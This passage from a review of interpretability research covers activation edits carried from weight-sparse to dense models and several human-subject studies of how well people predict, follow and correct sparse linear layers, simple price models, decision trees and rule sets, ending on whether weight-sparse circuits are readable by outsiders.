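The bridges can then carry an edit from the sparse model to the dense one. Suppose a channel in the sparse model has the value $a$ on the current prompt and would have the value $a'$ on a contrasting prompt. The edit to the dense model's activations is

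$$\Delta h = s\,(a'-a)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the decoder's row for that channel, rescaled to suit the dense model, and $s$ runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the full change.

The first test used a channel that records the type of quotation mark. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote, and the edit moved the channel towards its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. The second test used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, and the edit moved the channel towards its value for "while True". The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

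Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose both channels by hand, and each test used a different sparse model tied to the same dense one. The tests show that the dense model uses information in the directions the bridges found, but not that it computes this information through the same steps as the sparse model. Subtracting the dense model's activations on one prompt from its activations on the other would also give a direction that separates the two, and might steer the model just as well without a sparse model. A stronger test would take a prediction that depends on the sparse circuit's individual connections, such as the failure on long nested lists, and check it in the dense model tied to that circuit.

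## Experiments with human readers

Circuit size and automated scores are substitutes for directly measuring what people can do with a model after looking inside it. Researchers have mostly made such measurements on models far simpler than a sparse transformer, such as short lists of rules or linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The model closest to a sparse deep network in these experiments was an image classifier in which only the final layer was sparse.

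### A sparse final layer

The final layer of a deep classifier is a linear model. In ResNet-50, it computes scores for 1,000 classes from 2,048 features, which takes about 2 million weights. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) retrained only this layer, with a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties, and left the earlier layers dense. Each class then used about 20 to 30 features, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

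To test whether people could predict such a model, they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. The workers saw five features that the model used to recognise an unnamed class. Each feature was shown as a synthetic picture that strongly activated it, along with its importance on a scale from 0 to 100. The workers then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct choice was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class, regardless of what it showed. There were 1,000 tasks for each kind of final layer, with five workers per task, and random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time.

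| Photograph the model ranked highest | Correct, dense layer | Correct, sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Belonged to the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| Belonged to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

The percentages come from majority votes weighted by the workers' confidence, so they don't measure how often a single worker was right. The experiment used a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs, because such a network's features give more recognisable pictures. An ordinary network's features might have been harder to use.

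Sparsity made a handful of features more informative about the decision, but it did not make any feature clearer, because both layers drew on the same 2,048 features. The sparse layer used 39 features per class on average, and five of them account for more of its decision than five features do in a dense layer. In the ordinary ResNet-50, keeping only the ten most heavily weighted features per class gave 69.8% accuracy with the sparse layer and 58.5% with the dense one.

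Wong and colleagues also studied the sparse model's mistakes. Setting a single feature to zero corrected 26% of them according to the appendix, or over 30% according to the main text. Workers looked at 1,330 of these misclassified photographs without knowing the right answer or the model's answer. They judged the feature responsible for the mistake to be present 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. People could often see what had misled the model, but only after the researchers had found the mistake and the feature. The researchers didn't repeat this task with a dense model, so it doesn't show that sparsity helped.

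The researchers' own reading of a sparse layer uncovered a previously unknown fault. They examined a language model that others had trained to stop treating mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, words for identity groups made up 43% of the words displayed for features that counted against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that this version had labelled correctly changed its label to "non-toxic" 74.4% of the time. The original dense version labelled 62.2% of the altered comments non-toxic, so a prediction from the sparse layer also held for the dense one.

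### Predicting a model, following it and correcting it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured three abilities separately, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as 350,000 dollars per bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented. The gaps below are in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics.

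In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups with a model. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, worse even than those who saw no weights. Seeing the weights therefore helped people predict the model only when there were few weights. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices gave the same pattern.

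Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. People who saw two weights stayed no closer to its predictions than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights, and the data rule out a difference of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two-weight group reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant in the repeat experiment.

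The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far participants moved from their own initial estimate $u_1$ towards the model's prediction $m$:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|},$$

where $u_2$ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at 800,000 dollars, sees a prediction of 1,200,000 and settles on 1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure also showed no significant difference between the two groups.

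To test whether people caught mistakes, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The gap disappeared in the third, in which participants estimated every price before seeing the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, the gap was about 0.35, but it was not significant when a message warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the displayed numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment used only two-feature models, so the problem occurred even with few weights.

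### Why success at one task does not carry over

These tasks require different knowledge. Anyone who can see the weights can work out that three bathrooms add $1,050,000 to the model's prediction. To correct the model, a person also has to know that a third bathroom is worth much less in a one-bedroom apartment, which the weights don't show. To decide whether to follow the model, a person has to judge whether it is usually more accurate than they are.

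Readers' time and goals also matter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartment after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. The same weights hindered participants, who were pricing one apartment after another rather than searching for a failure. Gao and colleagues were also searching for failures when they used their bracket-counting circuit to predict two kinds of mistake, so their success doesn't show that someone using the model for ordinary work would notice such mistakes.

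Even two closely related tasks can give different results. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to calculate the yes-or-no output of three small models by following written steps, and then to decide what the output would be after a small change to one input. For the second task, participants could see their earlier working but had no space to redo it. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple attention check and said they had really tried. Logistic regression is a linear model whose total is converted into a probability. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each question.

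| Model | Calculated the output | Predicted the output after a change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Tiny neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% for the neural network was not reliably better than guessing after a correction for the number of statistical tests. Of the 556 people who calculated the network's output correctly, only 337 (61%) also got the question about the change right. Participants could evidently follow the arithmetic without learning much about how the network behaves. Slack and colleagues did not compare sparse networks with dense ones.

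*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of other user studies in which results for trust, understanding and task performance were also often inconsistent.

### The length and structure of rules

The most detailed evidence on logical formulas comes from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Participants used rules in DNF to decide which foods or medicines suited an imaginary alien, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied their length, the number of repeated conditions and the number of new concepts. For example, they might define "bad weather" as "rainy or windy" and use the name in later rules, or write out "rainy or windy" each time.

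The table gives the estimated change in response time, counting only correct answers.

| Change to the rules | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

New concepts, and writing them out, had significant effects for both recipes and medicines, while repetition had no significant effect for either. Length had significant effects for only one of the two, which was recipes according to the paper's text but medicines according to its table of results.

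Named concepts resemble the reusable intermediate results in a logic circuit. In this experiment, people were slower when the rules used named concepts than when they repeated the conditions. A more compact description can take longer to read, which is a problem for measuring readability by logical complexity or description length. However, each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, and names might save time when a concept recurs often or the reader already knows it.

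None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. That may be because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and analysed only 367 of 900 recruits, mainly those who had passed the practice questions. In the experiments on length, though, the odds of a correct answer were four to five and a half times lower when people had to judge the effect of a changed observation than when they had to work out the system's recommendation. The experiments varied the length of outputs but not the number of conditions per rule, so they don't show whether a few long rules are easier to use than many short ones.

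Which parts are best to count may also depend on the data. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) timed machine learning researchers as they worked out the predictions of decision trees that all met a minimum accuracy. A search program used these times to choose which tree to test next. On mushroom data, it moved towards trees with the fewest nodes and shortest paths, and on census data towards trees with the fewest features. Each result came from a single run of the search, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

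### Who has read a weight-sparse circuit

As of December 2026, people outside the research team do not appear to have read weight-sparse circuits in any published study. Gao and colleagues relied on circuit size, ablations and their own reading of three circuits. They checked their descriptions of individual nodes by changing activations by hand, and they suggest developing a measure closer to human understanding than circuit size. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored their descriptions of weights automatically, without human inspection.

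Recent human studies mostly check automated scores for the units of sparse autoencoders, which have sparse activations but usually dense weights. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators each made 450 predictions about when 30 such units would be active. Their predictions matched a language model's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated explanations of 40 units, and an automated score matched each researcher's verdict on more than 92% of them. These ratings measured how plausible the explanations were, not how faithful. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) is more relevant here because crowdworkers described and rated units taken from circuits, but they judged one unit at a time and did not trace how the units work together.

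These studies are small partly because interpreting units takes people a long time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people initially took part, and they needed an average of 25 minutes to interpret two units of an image model, one for bare branches and one for water. At that rate, interpreting the 12 nodes of the quotation circuit would take two and a half hours, not counting any connections. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* had over 1,900 participants and 30 people for each unit, but its multiple-choice questions also concerned single units.

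A direct test would give outside readers circuits for the same behaviour from a sparse model and a dense one, then ask them to predict the full models' answers to new prompts, including some that make the models fail. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted a classifier's answers from heat maps that overlapped the truly relevant region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. A similar control, using circuits with known errors, could show whether unfaithful explanations mislead readers.

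### From small models to sparse networks

A neuron with few inputs resembles a two-feature price model, since both add up a few weighted numbers, but the resemblance is weaker for a whole network. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) distinguishes explanations by their basic units, which may be raw inputs or derived concepts that mean something to the reader. Readers of a price model already know what "bathrooms" means, but readers of a circuit must first discover that channel 1249 records how deeply a list is nested. The features in Wong and colleagues' experiment were also unnamed, so it is a better guide to this difficulty than the price-model experiment.

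Layers add another difficulty. In the price model, an extra bathroom always adds the same amount, but the effect of a connection in a transformer can depend on other neurons and on where the attention heads attend. Slack and colleagues' participants were almost as good at calculating the neural network's output as the logistic regression's, but they were worse at predicting how a change would affect the network's output. The network also involved more arithmetic, so the layers may not explain the whole difference.

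Size also matters. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. The quotation circuit is far below that level, but the average circuits in Gao and colleagues' scaling experiments are well above it.

Finally, the price model consists entirely of the two weights and a constant, whereas a circuit leaves out most of its network. A reader could therefore understand a circuit perfectly and still mispredict the full network. This would happen with some of Drori's pronoun circuits, which followed a different rule from the full network.
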